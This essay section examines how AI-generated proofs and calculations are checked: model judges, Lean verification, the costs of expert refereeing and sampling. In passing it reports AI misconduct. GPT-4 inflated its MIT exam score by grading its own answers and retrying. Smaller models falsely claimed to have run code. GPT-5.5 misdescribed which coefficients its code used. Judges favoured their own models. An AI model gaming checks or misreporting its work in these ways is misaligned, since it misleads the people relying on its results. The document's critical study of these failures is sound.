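Judging a proof is harder than judging a final answer, but results from 2026 suggest that models have become fairly good at it on ordinary mathematics. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a model called Luna that judges each proof by voting on it eight times, and compares its votes with human annotators' verdicts on 600 proofs in subjects such as topology and probability.

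| Votes that found no error | Share of all proofs | Share with a substantive error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% |

Proofs with a single dissenting vote are four times as likely to contain a substantive error as proofs with none, so the votes are a very good guide to which proofs a person should read first. But about one in thirteen of the proofs with no dissenting votes still had such an error. The judge was also sometimes too strict, since the annotators accepted about 18% of the proofs it rejected.

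*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses a rule that passes a proof only if all three model judges pass it. Its verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. The rule passed 45 that the human failed, and failed 76 that the human passed. In 32 of those 45 cases, the human had given 4 or 5 marks out of 7. The judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give a mostly correct proof with a gap either a pass or almost no marks. This makes their errors less serious as marking, but someone who needs the theorem still can't use a proof with a gap.

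The human grader may have been wrong in some of these cases. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the disagreements with the source of each verdict hidden. It agreed with the human in 22 and with the judges in 18, but another model's verdict can't settle who was right.

A single reading by one model judge is not very reliable. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), one set of marks from the model Nemotron had a correlation of 0.56 with human marks on 90 proofs. Averaging five readings raised this to 0.73, and combining different models raised it above 0.8. But these judges had reference solutions and a marking scheme, which nobody has for a new problem.

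A model judge's comments are worth reading as well as its mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which is mainly about students' work, finds that model judges give too many marks to solutions that follow a plausible path or reach the right end point. In two of its examples, the judge identified the key error but still marked the solution too high.

### A perfect score on MIT's exams

An early case shows what can happen when a model marks its own answers and nobody checks the marks. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023) presented 4,550 questions from exams and assignments in MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. Its abstract, quoted in Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree*, reported that GPT-4 with suitable prompts achieved "a perfect solve rate" on a test set without images. The paper had 15 authors, including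 several MIT professors, according to iSchools' *News Feature*.

GPT-4 both answered the questions and graded the answers. In the code, part of which Tencent Cloud reposted, GPT-4 compared each answer with the official solution. If it marked an answer wrong, the program prompted it to try again, stopping at the first answer marked correct.

With this design, the grader can hide a failure by passing a single wrong answer. Suppose GPT-4 can't solve a question, and the grader passes a wrong answer 10% of the time. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even a perfect grader would inflate the score, because the program stops as soon as an answer matches the official solution. On a question with four options, a model that guesses a different option each time is certain to succeed by the fourth attempt.

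Comparing an answer with a key is easier than judging it without one, but models still make mistakes. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the highest accuracy in any subject was 96.5%, achieved in chemistry by a model trained specifically for such comparisons.

Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, exposed the problems with GPT-4's perfect score. They came across the paper on June 16, 2023, and within two hours had concluded that the test set was suspect. A significant part of it was contaminated in a way that gave the model the answers. Some questions were also incomplete, according to Analytics India Magazine, so GPT-4 couldn't have answered them correctly. A perfect score on a test with unanswerable questions has to be wrong, and it took a person reading the questions to notice.

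Chowdhuri and colleagues ran GPT-4 again without worked examples. They marked the answers by hand, with help from volunteers who had PhD-level expertise. Among the first 96 questions, about 58% of the answers were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. These marks were preliminary, but the gap from 100% is too large for marking errors to explain.

Two years later, Nie and colleagues found that simple language-model judges still overrated answers from the same model and from other models by the same company. Their three-stage judge largely removed this bias.

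### Running the calculation

When an answer is a number, a model can write a program to calculate it and a computer can run the program. Running the program confirms that the number is its output, but not that the program solves the problem in the question.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. Models had to write Python programs, and the researchers graded the output. The best model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on, got 97.6% right.

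Running the code prevented several kinds of error. Finding the diameter of a tiny airborne particle, for example, requires a correction factor that itself depends on the diameter, so the calculation has to be repeated until the value settles. Models that answered in prose often stopped after one round or only stated that more rounds were needed, whereas their programs could finish the calculation. On three problems, GPT-5.5's written derivation sometimes ran out of space before reaching an answer, although its code solved them.

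Execution also exposes invented calculations. Ran and colleagues found ten responses, all from smaller models, that contained false claims of having run a computation. They searched only for telltale phrases in the visible response, so they may have missed others.

Asking models to write code improved accuracy only modestly, with differences within about 3 percentage points for models that can program. Most of the remaining errors are in choosing what to calculate. To study these errors, Ran and colleagues wrote 67 "trap" problems, each of which changes one detail of an ordinary problem so that the usual method no longer applies. Models solved only 42% of the problems in which the change pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range. In the clearest case, seven of the nine model configurations gave exactly the wrong value the researchers had predicted.

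The strongest configuration fell for only 3% of the traps based on problems it could otherwise solve, compared with 36% for the weakest. The 3% is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 had proposed most of the traps and the researchers kept only those that a leading model could solve.

Almost every model failed one ordinary textbook problem, and only 2 of 48 attempts succeeded. The task was to work out how smoke spreads on a completely overcast night, using a set of coefficients named after Turner. GPT-5.5 described its code as using Turner's coefficients, but the code contained a different set, named after Briggs. DeepSeek-V4-pro went wrong earlier, by treating the air as stable because it was night. Clouds keep the ground from cooling, so the air on an overcast night is neutral. Such programs run without an error message, so a reader has to recognize the coefficients, or know how clouds affect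 the air, to see what is wrong.

Comparing several models' programs would not have been a safe alternative. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 attempts returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have confirmed it. To guard against this in their own answer key, Ran and colleagues required models from three companies to agree on each reference answer, and an expert then re-derived the calculation for all 436 problems. Their automatic checks also raised too many false alarms to be used alone, so an expert ruled on every flagged case.

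### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, takes much less judgment to check. The encyclopedia entry *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a tiny example, a proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. Checking this proof takes five steps.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean. A harder statement would use definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library of verified mathematics.
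2. A person or a model writes the proof. It starts from h, a proof of "p and q". The right half of h proves q and the left half proves p, so the author pairs the right half with the left half.
3. Lean converts this into an object in its logical language, with every step explicit. Authors can use programs called tactics to find steps for them, but those steps have to appear in the object too.
4. A small program called the kernel checks the object against the rules of the logic. If the author had paired the two halves in their original order, they would prove "p and q" instead of "q and p", and Lean would reject the proof.
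5. Lean lists the axioms that the proof depends on, which are the statements it assumes without proof. Lean's *Axioms* describes three that come with the language. Any others need a close look, because the author may have assumed the very thing to be proved.

Each rule leads only from true statements to true statements, so if the axioms are true, the conclusion of a proof that passes must also be true, however the author found the proof. First Proof's referees had to search for the vague sentence that hid a gap, but Lean has no equivalent of "by standard arguments". The nearest thing is a placeholder for a missing step, which adds an entry to the list of axioms the proof relies on.

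Everything therefore depends on the kernel, so its developers keep it small. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as having the minimum machinery needed to build and check statements in Lean's logic. But even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they released a fix within an hour of the formal report.

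Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one that can verify all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the original. The bug in July did not affect another independent checker, nanoda, although Lean (2026) warned that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. Such a proof would have to be written to deceive, or come from a model that had found the loophole while searching for any proof that passes. An honest mistake is very unlikely to get through both checkers.

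### Whether the formal statement matches the question

Lean checks a proof of the statement it is given, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural first attempt at stating the theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3, is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

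A translation mistake that makes a statement false would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. It is more dangerous to make the statement easier to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator writes "even prime" instead of "even number", the new statement has a one-line proof, because no even prime is greater than 2. The kernel would accept that proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

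Similarly, in February 2026 a website presented a formal solution to one of the mathematician Ben Green's open problems. A contributor to a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026) pointed out that the proved statement was a trivial bound already in the literature. Somebody had mistakenly labeled it as open.

A tool called Comparator can automate part of this check. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the program checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. This prevents a model from changing the statement unnoticed, but the person may still have written the wrong statement.

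For many theorems, a mathematician who knows Lean can compare the two versions of the statement in a few minutes. For others, the statement is very long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement needs around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

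The existence of the proof is some evidence that those definitions are right. The theorem states that the list is complete, so if a definition had left out a real group, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that let in too much might not cause a failure. This is one reason it matters how people build libraries of formal mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

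When a company announces that a result comes with Lean code, the exact wording matters, as OpenAI's releases show. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that in August 2026 the company announced ten solutions, each with a Lean certificate. Of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena. The three manuscripts it withdrew over a sign error had none. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised more formalizations.

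The Lean code that accompanies a theorem doesn't always prove the main result. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 (13%) whose code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" might assume it did.

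The same distinction applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but a reader needs the written argument for that claim.

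### Questions that Lean can't check

Formal proof is an option only when the question can be stated precisely in mathematical terms. Questions about a diagnosis, the meaning of a poem or the cause of a war can't be. Neither can most questions in biology and chemistry, where the answer depends on what happens in the world.

Physics is in between because its derivations are mathematics, which Lean could in principle check, but the necessary libraries are often missing. In February 2026 a paper presented a formula for particle scattering that GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured and an internal OpenAI model had proved. According to the paper, quoted in another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the solution "was checked by hand" using a known recursion and several properties that the formula ought to have. One Lean user noted that a formal version would probably need a lot more than Mathlib contains.

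Even with a complete library, Lean couldn't check the first step of a physics problem, which is choosing a formula that suits the conditions. It could confirm that a concentration of smoke follows from a formula and a set of coefficients, but not that the formula suits an overcast night, unless someone had already written that rule into the statement. The physics errors that Ansari and colleagues found often arise in this first step.

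### Where a program can replace the expert

A machine check can already replace the expert when people agree on the formal statement in advance. *Lean Eval*, a collection of formal problems for AI systems, works this way. People write each trusted statement once, and a solution then counts if and only if the checker, Comparator, accepts it. No mathematician has to read the thousands of proofs that models might submit. A university could do the same with a bank of practice theorems.

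Some closed-answer questions have an equally decisive check that needs no formal proof. If a model gives factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them. If it gives a solution to an equation, a calculator can substitute it back in, though this doesn't show that there are no other solutions.

When a new theorem has a formal proof, an expert needs to check only the statement rather than the whole proof. In a first-person account quoted on skybrian-links, a mathematician received a 12-page AI-generated counterexample in July 2026 and refused to read it until it was in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line formal version, written by Claude Fable. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. People still have to explain what a proof means. Axios' *AI math startup's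 proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that mathematicians working with Axiom's system write an explanation for each formal proof.

Elsewhere, automatic checks mainly reduce the number of answers an expert has to see. Of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, Sedoc and colleagues found 107 on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer eight times and the verifier accepted it. Only 4 of those 107 answers were wrong. An expert who read just the other 91 would do less than half the work and still see 29 of the model's 33 errors.

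The savings are similar for proofs, but the remaining risk is higher. If an expert read only the proofs that drew at least one objection in Luna's eight votes, they would skip 423 of every 1,000. About 32 of the skipped proofs would contain a substantive error.

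## What checking costs and how the cost grows

Automatic checks can reduce the number of answers an expert has to read, but somebody still has to pay the expert to read the rest. The sixth premise is that the benefit of this reading is worth the cost. That premise gets harder to defend as models improve, because the expert has to read more right answers for every wrong one they find.

### Four terms in the bill

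Suppose an education company publishes a model's worked solutions and pays experts to check some of them. (These figures are invented.) The model writes N = 10,000 solutions a month. The company sends experts a share s of 5%, which makes 500 checks. Each check takes a time t of 15 minutes, or 125 hours in all. At an hourly rate w of $100, the company pays $12,500 a month. In general,

cost = N × s × t × w.

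The number of answers, N, grows as the model is used more, and can grow much faster than the number of people able to check them. Harder questions take longer to check, and the hourly rate tends to be higher too, since fewer people can judge a research proof than a mechanics exercise. The company has the most direct control over s, the share of answers checked. If N doubles and the budget stays the same, s has to fall from 5% to 2.5%.

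Difficulty can raise the cost even more than volume does. If the company switched from textbook exercises to research-level proofs that each took 12 hours to check, the same 500 checks a month would cost $600,000.

### What First Proof spent

In June 2026, thirty referees met for two days to grade the 39 solutions in the second batch of First Proof. If all of them attended throughout and worked eight-hour days, they spent 60 expert-days, or about 12 hours per solution. Each solution had two or three referees, so each referee spent roughly four to six hours on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced ten of the solutions for $117, and the three academic harnesses cost between $1,014 and $4,799.

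Abouzaid and colleagues gave each referee only "modest research funding", so we have to assume a price for this time. At $100 an hour, the refereeing would have cost $48,000, or about $1,230 per solution.

| System | Solutions | Computing cost | Computing cost per solution | Checking cost compared with computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | $117 | $12 | 105 times |
| Momus | 10 | $1,014 | $101 | 12 times |
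| ProofCouncil | 9 | $3,186 | $354 | 3.5 times |
| Moonshot Harness | 10 | $4,799 | $480 | 2.6 times |

The $100 hourly rate is a guess, but at anything above about 95 cents an hour, checking a ChatGPT solution cost more than producing it. For the Moonshot Harness, the most expensive system, the break-even rate was about $39 an hour.

The hours are also uncertain. Some referees may have left early, and judging correctness alone would have taken less time, since they all had to comment on novelty, writing and citations too. But the estimate leaves out travel and the editors' work of turning the reports into verdicts. The two-day figure is the length of the meeting, which reflects how much time the organizers could arrange and may be less than a thorough check of every solution needs.

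The time per solution must have varied a lot. One of Momus's proofs had two false inequalities on its first page. A referee could reject them by scaling up both boxes in the problem by a factor c, because one side of each inequality then grows as c⁴ and the other as c⁵. But Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so clunky that they took a mathematician hours to decipher.

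Fixing an error can also take more work than finding it. On problem 8, the referees spent a long time working out how to fill a gap in ProofCouncil's proof. On problem 10, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's solution.

Academics often do this kind of refereeing without pay, which makes it easy to overlook the time it takes away from research or teaching. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert says the people who contributed problems discussed whether they should be paid. Gilbert notes that mathematicians usually do such work "for free", whereas a business would certainly pay for it.

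By the third batch in October, computing had become much cheaper. According to First Proof, OpenAI's entry cost $36, down from $117, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, down from about $3,200. Refereeing took about as much time as before, with thirty reviewers again meeting for two days, this time at Carnegie Mellon University. They had at most 45 solutions to check, because Anthropic's Siege had declined five problems. Each solution therefore took about 1.3 expert-days, or $1,070 at the same assumed rate. Checking a solution from OpenAI's model now cost about 300 times as much as producing it.

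The five questions Siege left blank probably saved the referees six or seven expert-days of checking. Unless a benchmark penalizes wrong answers, most people who send out a model's answers have no reason to withhold the doubtful ones, because someone else checks them.

### The price of catching one error

Let c be the cost of one check, which is t × w. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, and d the share of wrong answers that the checker detects. Checking n answers costs nc. About ne of the answers are wrong, and the checker catches ned of them. The cost per error caught is therefore

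nc/(ned) = c/(ed).

Each check costs the education company $25. If its experts catch 80% of errors, the cost per error caught depends on the model's error rate as follows.

| Error rate | Answers checked per error caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | $312.50 |
| 1% | 125 | $3,125 |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | $31,250 |

Each time the error rate falls tenfold, catching an error costs ten times as much, even though the expert does the same work on each answer.

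The same thing seems to have happened in First Proof. In June, three of ProofCouncil's nine solutions failed, so the referees spent about 4.6 expert-days for each failure they found. In October, only one of its ten solutions failed, and the figure rose to about 13. OpenAI's model had five failures in June and three in October, and its figure rose from about 3.1 to 4.4. These figures are accurate only if the referees missed no failures and spent equal time on every solution. There were also so few failures that one more for ProofCouncil in October would have brought its figure below seven.

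As e falls, c and d will probably change, because a better model's remaining errors may take longer to find or the checker may miss them more often. If the company's experts detected only half the errors at an error rate of 1%, each caught error would cost $5,000 instead of $3,125.

A lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer errors. If a model is wrong a tenth as often but people ask it ten times as many questions, they get the same number of wrong answers, scattered among about ten times as many right ones.

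### When a check pays for itself

By the rule in the first section, a check pays if it prevents more loss than it costs, counting the harm from rejecting right answers. That harm is small if every rejection leads to a second look. With L again as the loss from relying on a wrong answer, a check is then worth its cost when

e × d × L > c.

Dividing both sides by ed gives L > c/(ed), so a check is worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost per error caught. At an error rate of 1%, the company's $25 check is justified only if a wrong solution would cause more than $3,125 of damage. A mistake in one student's homework would rarely cause that much, but a mistake in an engineer's load calculation easily could.

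The smallest loss that justifies a check can be similar for very different questions. GPT-6 Astra failed on three of the ten problems in October. If referees detect 90% of such failures and a check costs $1,070, checking one of its proofs is justified when an error would lose at least about $4,000. The check takes over 40 times as long as the company's check, but the proof is 30 times as likely to be wrong. A mathematician who spent a month building on a false lemma would lose about 160 hours, or $16,000 at the same hourly rate, so that lemma is well worth checking.

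Checking rejected answers a second time adds to the cost. If experts reject 80% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and a second check costs as much as the first, the second checks add about 10% to the bill when 10% of answers are wrong, and about 3% when 1% are wrong.

The error rate, e, is often the hardest number to supply, because benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular company's questions. The company can estimate e by checking a random sample of the model's answers to those questions.

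### What a random sample can show

If a share e of a large batch is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 299, this chance is just under 5%, and it is smaller for any higher e. So if an expert checks 299 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the batch are wrong.

To support a claim that the error rate is below e, experts have to check roughly 3/e answers, which is about 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. At 15 minutes each, 300 checks take 75 hours and cost $7,500, while 3,000 cost $75,000. For proofs like those in First Proof, even 300 checks would take about 460 expert-days, or roughly two years of one person's work.

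The required sample does not grow with the batch. Checking 300 answers and finding no errors supports the claim that fewer than 1% are wrong equally well for a batch of 10,000 or a million, so sampling remains practical when the batch is too large for other methods. A single error in the sample raises the number needed to about 470. If experts notice only 80% of errors, they need to check about 373 answers without finding an error.

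The sample also has to be random, and even a random sample with no errors can miss a topic where the error rate is much higher. Suppose the company's batch contains 9,000 mechanics problems and 1,000 quantum mechanics problems. A random sample of 300 will include about 30 quantum problems. If those 30 contain no errors, the error rate on quantum problems is probably below 10%, but it could still be well above 1%. Nearly 100 of the quantum solutions could be wrong, and if all the mechanics solutions were right, the error rate for the whole batch would still be under 1%. To estimate the error rate on quantum problems more precisely, the company would have to sample them separately.

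A clean sample, like an exam score, doesn't show whether any particular answer is right. If experts check 300 of 10,000 solutions and find no errors, the error rate could still be just under 1%, which would leave almost 100 wrong solutions among the 9,700 that nobody read. If a second model disagrees with one of those unread answers, the chance that the answer is wrong may be far above 1%. A clean sample can therefore justify publishing unread practice solutions, but someone with a lot to lose if a particular answer is wrong still needs that answer checked.

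The result also goes out of date if the company changes the model or starts asking it harder questions, because the old sample no longer represents the answers the company publishes.

### Sending experts the right answers

The most effective way to spend fewer expert hours is to choose which answers the experts see. This raises the error rate e among the answers they read, though each check takes just as long. In the earlier example with two models whose errors are correlated, the first model was wrong on 59% of the questions where the two disagreed and 4.7% of those where they agreed. With a $25 check that detects 80% of errors, each caught error would cost about $53 where the models disagreed and $670 where they agreed.

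The amount of computing a system used may also help indicate whether its solution is correct. ProofCouncil's computing cost less than $100 for each of four problems in June, and all four solutions passed. It cost more than $300 for each of the other five, and three of those solutions failed. Similarly, four of the Moonshot Harness's five failures were among its five most expensive solutions.

If an editor had sent referees only the five most expensive solutions from each harness, the referees would have read 10 of the 19 solutions and caught 7 of the 8 failures. Failures may cost more because a harness keeps working when its internal checks find problems. But the pattern comes from only 19 solutions, and nobody predicted it. It also didn't hold for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which cost between $8 and $16 on every problem.

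The rule for sending an answer to an expert depends on e × L, so the size of the possible loss matters as well as the chance of error. An answer with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss deserves a check more than one with a 50% chance of causing a $100 loss. A company that selected answers only by the model's confidence would check the second and skip the first.

In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues sent experts only the rejected answers on four of the benchmarks. Those 250 answers still took 502 reviews, including second opinions and rulings on disagreements. An estimate of t should include this repeated work.

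When experts check only selected answers, they don't learn how many errors remain in the rest. They can estimate this number with fairly little extra reading by checking a random sample of the unread answers. If the physicists had also checked a random 59 of the accepted answers and found no errors, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. This would have increased the number of questions they had to read by less than a quarter.

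### Making each answer quicker to check

People can also ask for answers that take less time to check, with terms defined, long proofs divided into lemmas, and figures where they are customary. First Proof referees complained that one of the June solutions used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and that another put every step into a single dense proof. They also noted that none of the solutions to problem 7 included a figure, although a mathematician in that area would expect one.

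These problems persisted in October. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven out of ten for ProofCouncil, which uses the same model. Extra work by the system can therefore make the reader's job easier, but a third of ProofCouncil's solutions still had negative average scores for writing quality.

A shorter answer isn't always easier to check. If a proof skips its hardest step, the referee has to supply it. It is probably better to ask a model to cut routine algebra, give an exact reference for every result it borrows and identify the hardest step. No one seems to have measured how many hours this would save.

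Formal proofs can save the most time because a program rejects the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, who accepted only formal proofs, gave each AI system a budget of $300 per open problem. No mathematician had to read GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts at 66 of the 68 problems. In June, checking First Proof's 22 failed solutions took about 34 expert-days, assuming they took as long to check as the other solutions.

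### Help from a model

The best measured saving comes from a related task, marking students' exam scripts. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) timed six experienced graders on tests from two undergraduate mathematics courses in Brussels. GPT-5.1 marked each handwritten answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed marking scheme. A grader then looked at the answer, the marks and the model's reasons, and either accepted the highest of the five marks or changed it.

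A model's help cut the time spent marking students' answers by 23.3% on average. The saving is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 40.5%, and the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 16%. In two of the twelve comparisons, the grader was slower with the model's help. The result may not carry over to checking a model's answers, since students make different errors from models and a new question has no marking scheme.

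The saving was modest partly because a person still reviewed every script. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no threshold for disagreement among the model's five marks that reliably separated real marking errors from random variation, so they could not use disagreement to identify the scripts that needed attention, as they had hoped. A reliable threshold might have let graders skip many scripts.

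A saving of this size would reduce the education company's cost per error caught from $3,125 to about $2,400 if the experts still noticed 80% of errors. They might notice fewer, because graders' marks tended to cluster around the model's, which suggests that the graders used its mark as a starting point. If a similar effect lowered the experts' detection rate to 61%, it would cancel the whole saving.

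Automatic checks are getting cheaper too. Grayzel, who studied the rule that passes a proof only if three model judges agree, also tested cheaper judges on 200 proofs. Three downloadable models agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as the leading models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at as little as a hundredth of the cost. But the judges were given a correct proof and a marking scheme to compare with, and an expert has to write those.

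### Sharing the result of a check

A check costs the same however many people use the answer. If k people rely on it and each would lose L from an error, the rule becomes

k × e × d × L > c.

Suppose an error in a homework solution wastes $5 worth of a student's time. If 1% of solutions contain an error and a check catches 80% of errors, checking a solution is worth 4 cents to one student, far less than the $25 it costs. If 1,000 students use the solution, the check is worth $40. A publisher should therefore check solutions to popular exercises, even though no single student would pay for it.

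The checked answer itself has to be shared, because the model may give a different one if asked again. Ansari and colleagues have released corrected questions and reference solutions for two of their benchmarks, so anyone who tests a model on those benchmarks can use the experts' work.

*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a website where mathematicians can openly discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. Readers would not each have to start again, but people would still have to do the first check, because posting a proof on a shared site doesn't make it more reliable.

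A shared archive of formal proofs must also check that each formal statement matches the result it is meant to express. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive that used AI to review this match and other qualities, such as novelty. The median estimated price per report was $0.20 across 285 reports, but $89.03 across six reports from a newer version of the service. The two estimates use different pricing methods, so the increase is only approximate. Even the higher price is less than that of an hour of expert time at $100 an hour, although a person may still need to settle questions raised in a report.

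### Too few qualified people

The cost model assumes that anyone willing to pay w can find an expert, which is often false for research-level questions. Ansari and colleagues had more than 30 auditors, most of them at Yale, but needed people who knew each problem's subfield. Because they couldn't always find them, they left out 14 of CritPt's 70 physics problems and got only one review for 54 of the 250 rejected answers on other benchmarks.

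First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem in June. For some proofs, even fewer people are qualified to referee. One referee wrote that only "the limited number of experts" in the area could understand ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 as written.

OpenAI's October manuscripts show how quickly such a shortage could grow. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. About 216 of the results lacked a complete formal proof. If reading each of those took one and a half expert-days, as in First Proof, the total would be over 320 expert-days, or more than five meetings of thirty referees. The total could be much higher, since First Proof limited its solutions to 12 pages.

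Several mathematicians and computer scientists therefore see checking as a growing bottleneck. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, told Moskowitz that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". In the spring, Daniel Litt similarly told Howlett that a crucial mistake in a model's work can be hidden deep inside a tedious calculation, and that the mathematics profession was not adapting to what was coming.

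In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton describe OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts as industrial pollution and predict that "the finite supply of human attention will lose the race" to separate good results from bad ones.

This prediction seems too strong if the aim is only to avoid relying on false results. An incorrect manuscript does no harm if nobody uses it, so its L is close to zero and nobody has to check it yet. The danger comes when someone builds on it without checking, and that person has a reason to get it checked. Results with complete formal proofs also need much less checking, although Leech and colleagues reported on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

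DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger argument about understanding. A machine-checked proof can establish a theorem without giving anyone a new idea, and somebody has to read the proof to find the idea in it. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise write that the effect of AI solutions on mathematics will depend on experts understanding them, and that this work "has only begun". Litt, though, sees such reading as the purpose of the job. He told Howlett that mathematicians with access to a library of every possible proof would be excited and start work at once. On that view, much of the time spent on a good proof doesn't count as checking.

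Models may take over much of the reading, which is the most direct challenge to the bottleneck view. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by ProofCouncil team leader Tim Gehrunger, reports that many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Gehrunger also reports that a search for counterexamples to papers' claims found a major error in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of 137 from August and September.

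Those percentages correspond to 39 and 2 papers. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but AI reviews may not have caused it, because the newer papers may have differed in other ways. The figures also leave out any errors the search missed.

Better reviewing programs can find errors that other reviewers miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a program called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. In another AI-assisted manuscript, three reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found nothing, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

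Experts confirmed the mistakes in the OpenAI preprints. This still requires expertise, but judging a specific objection usually takes much less time than searching a whole paper for errors. Checking only the program's objections doesn't catch the errors it misses. To find out how common such errors are, experts would have to read a random sample of the papers it passed.
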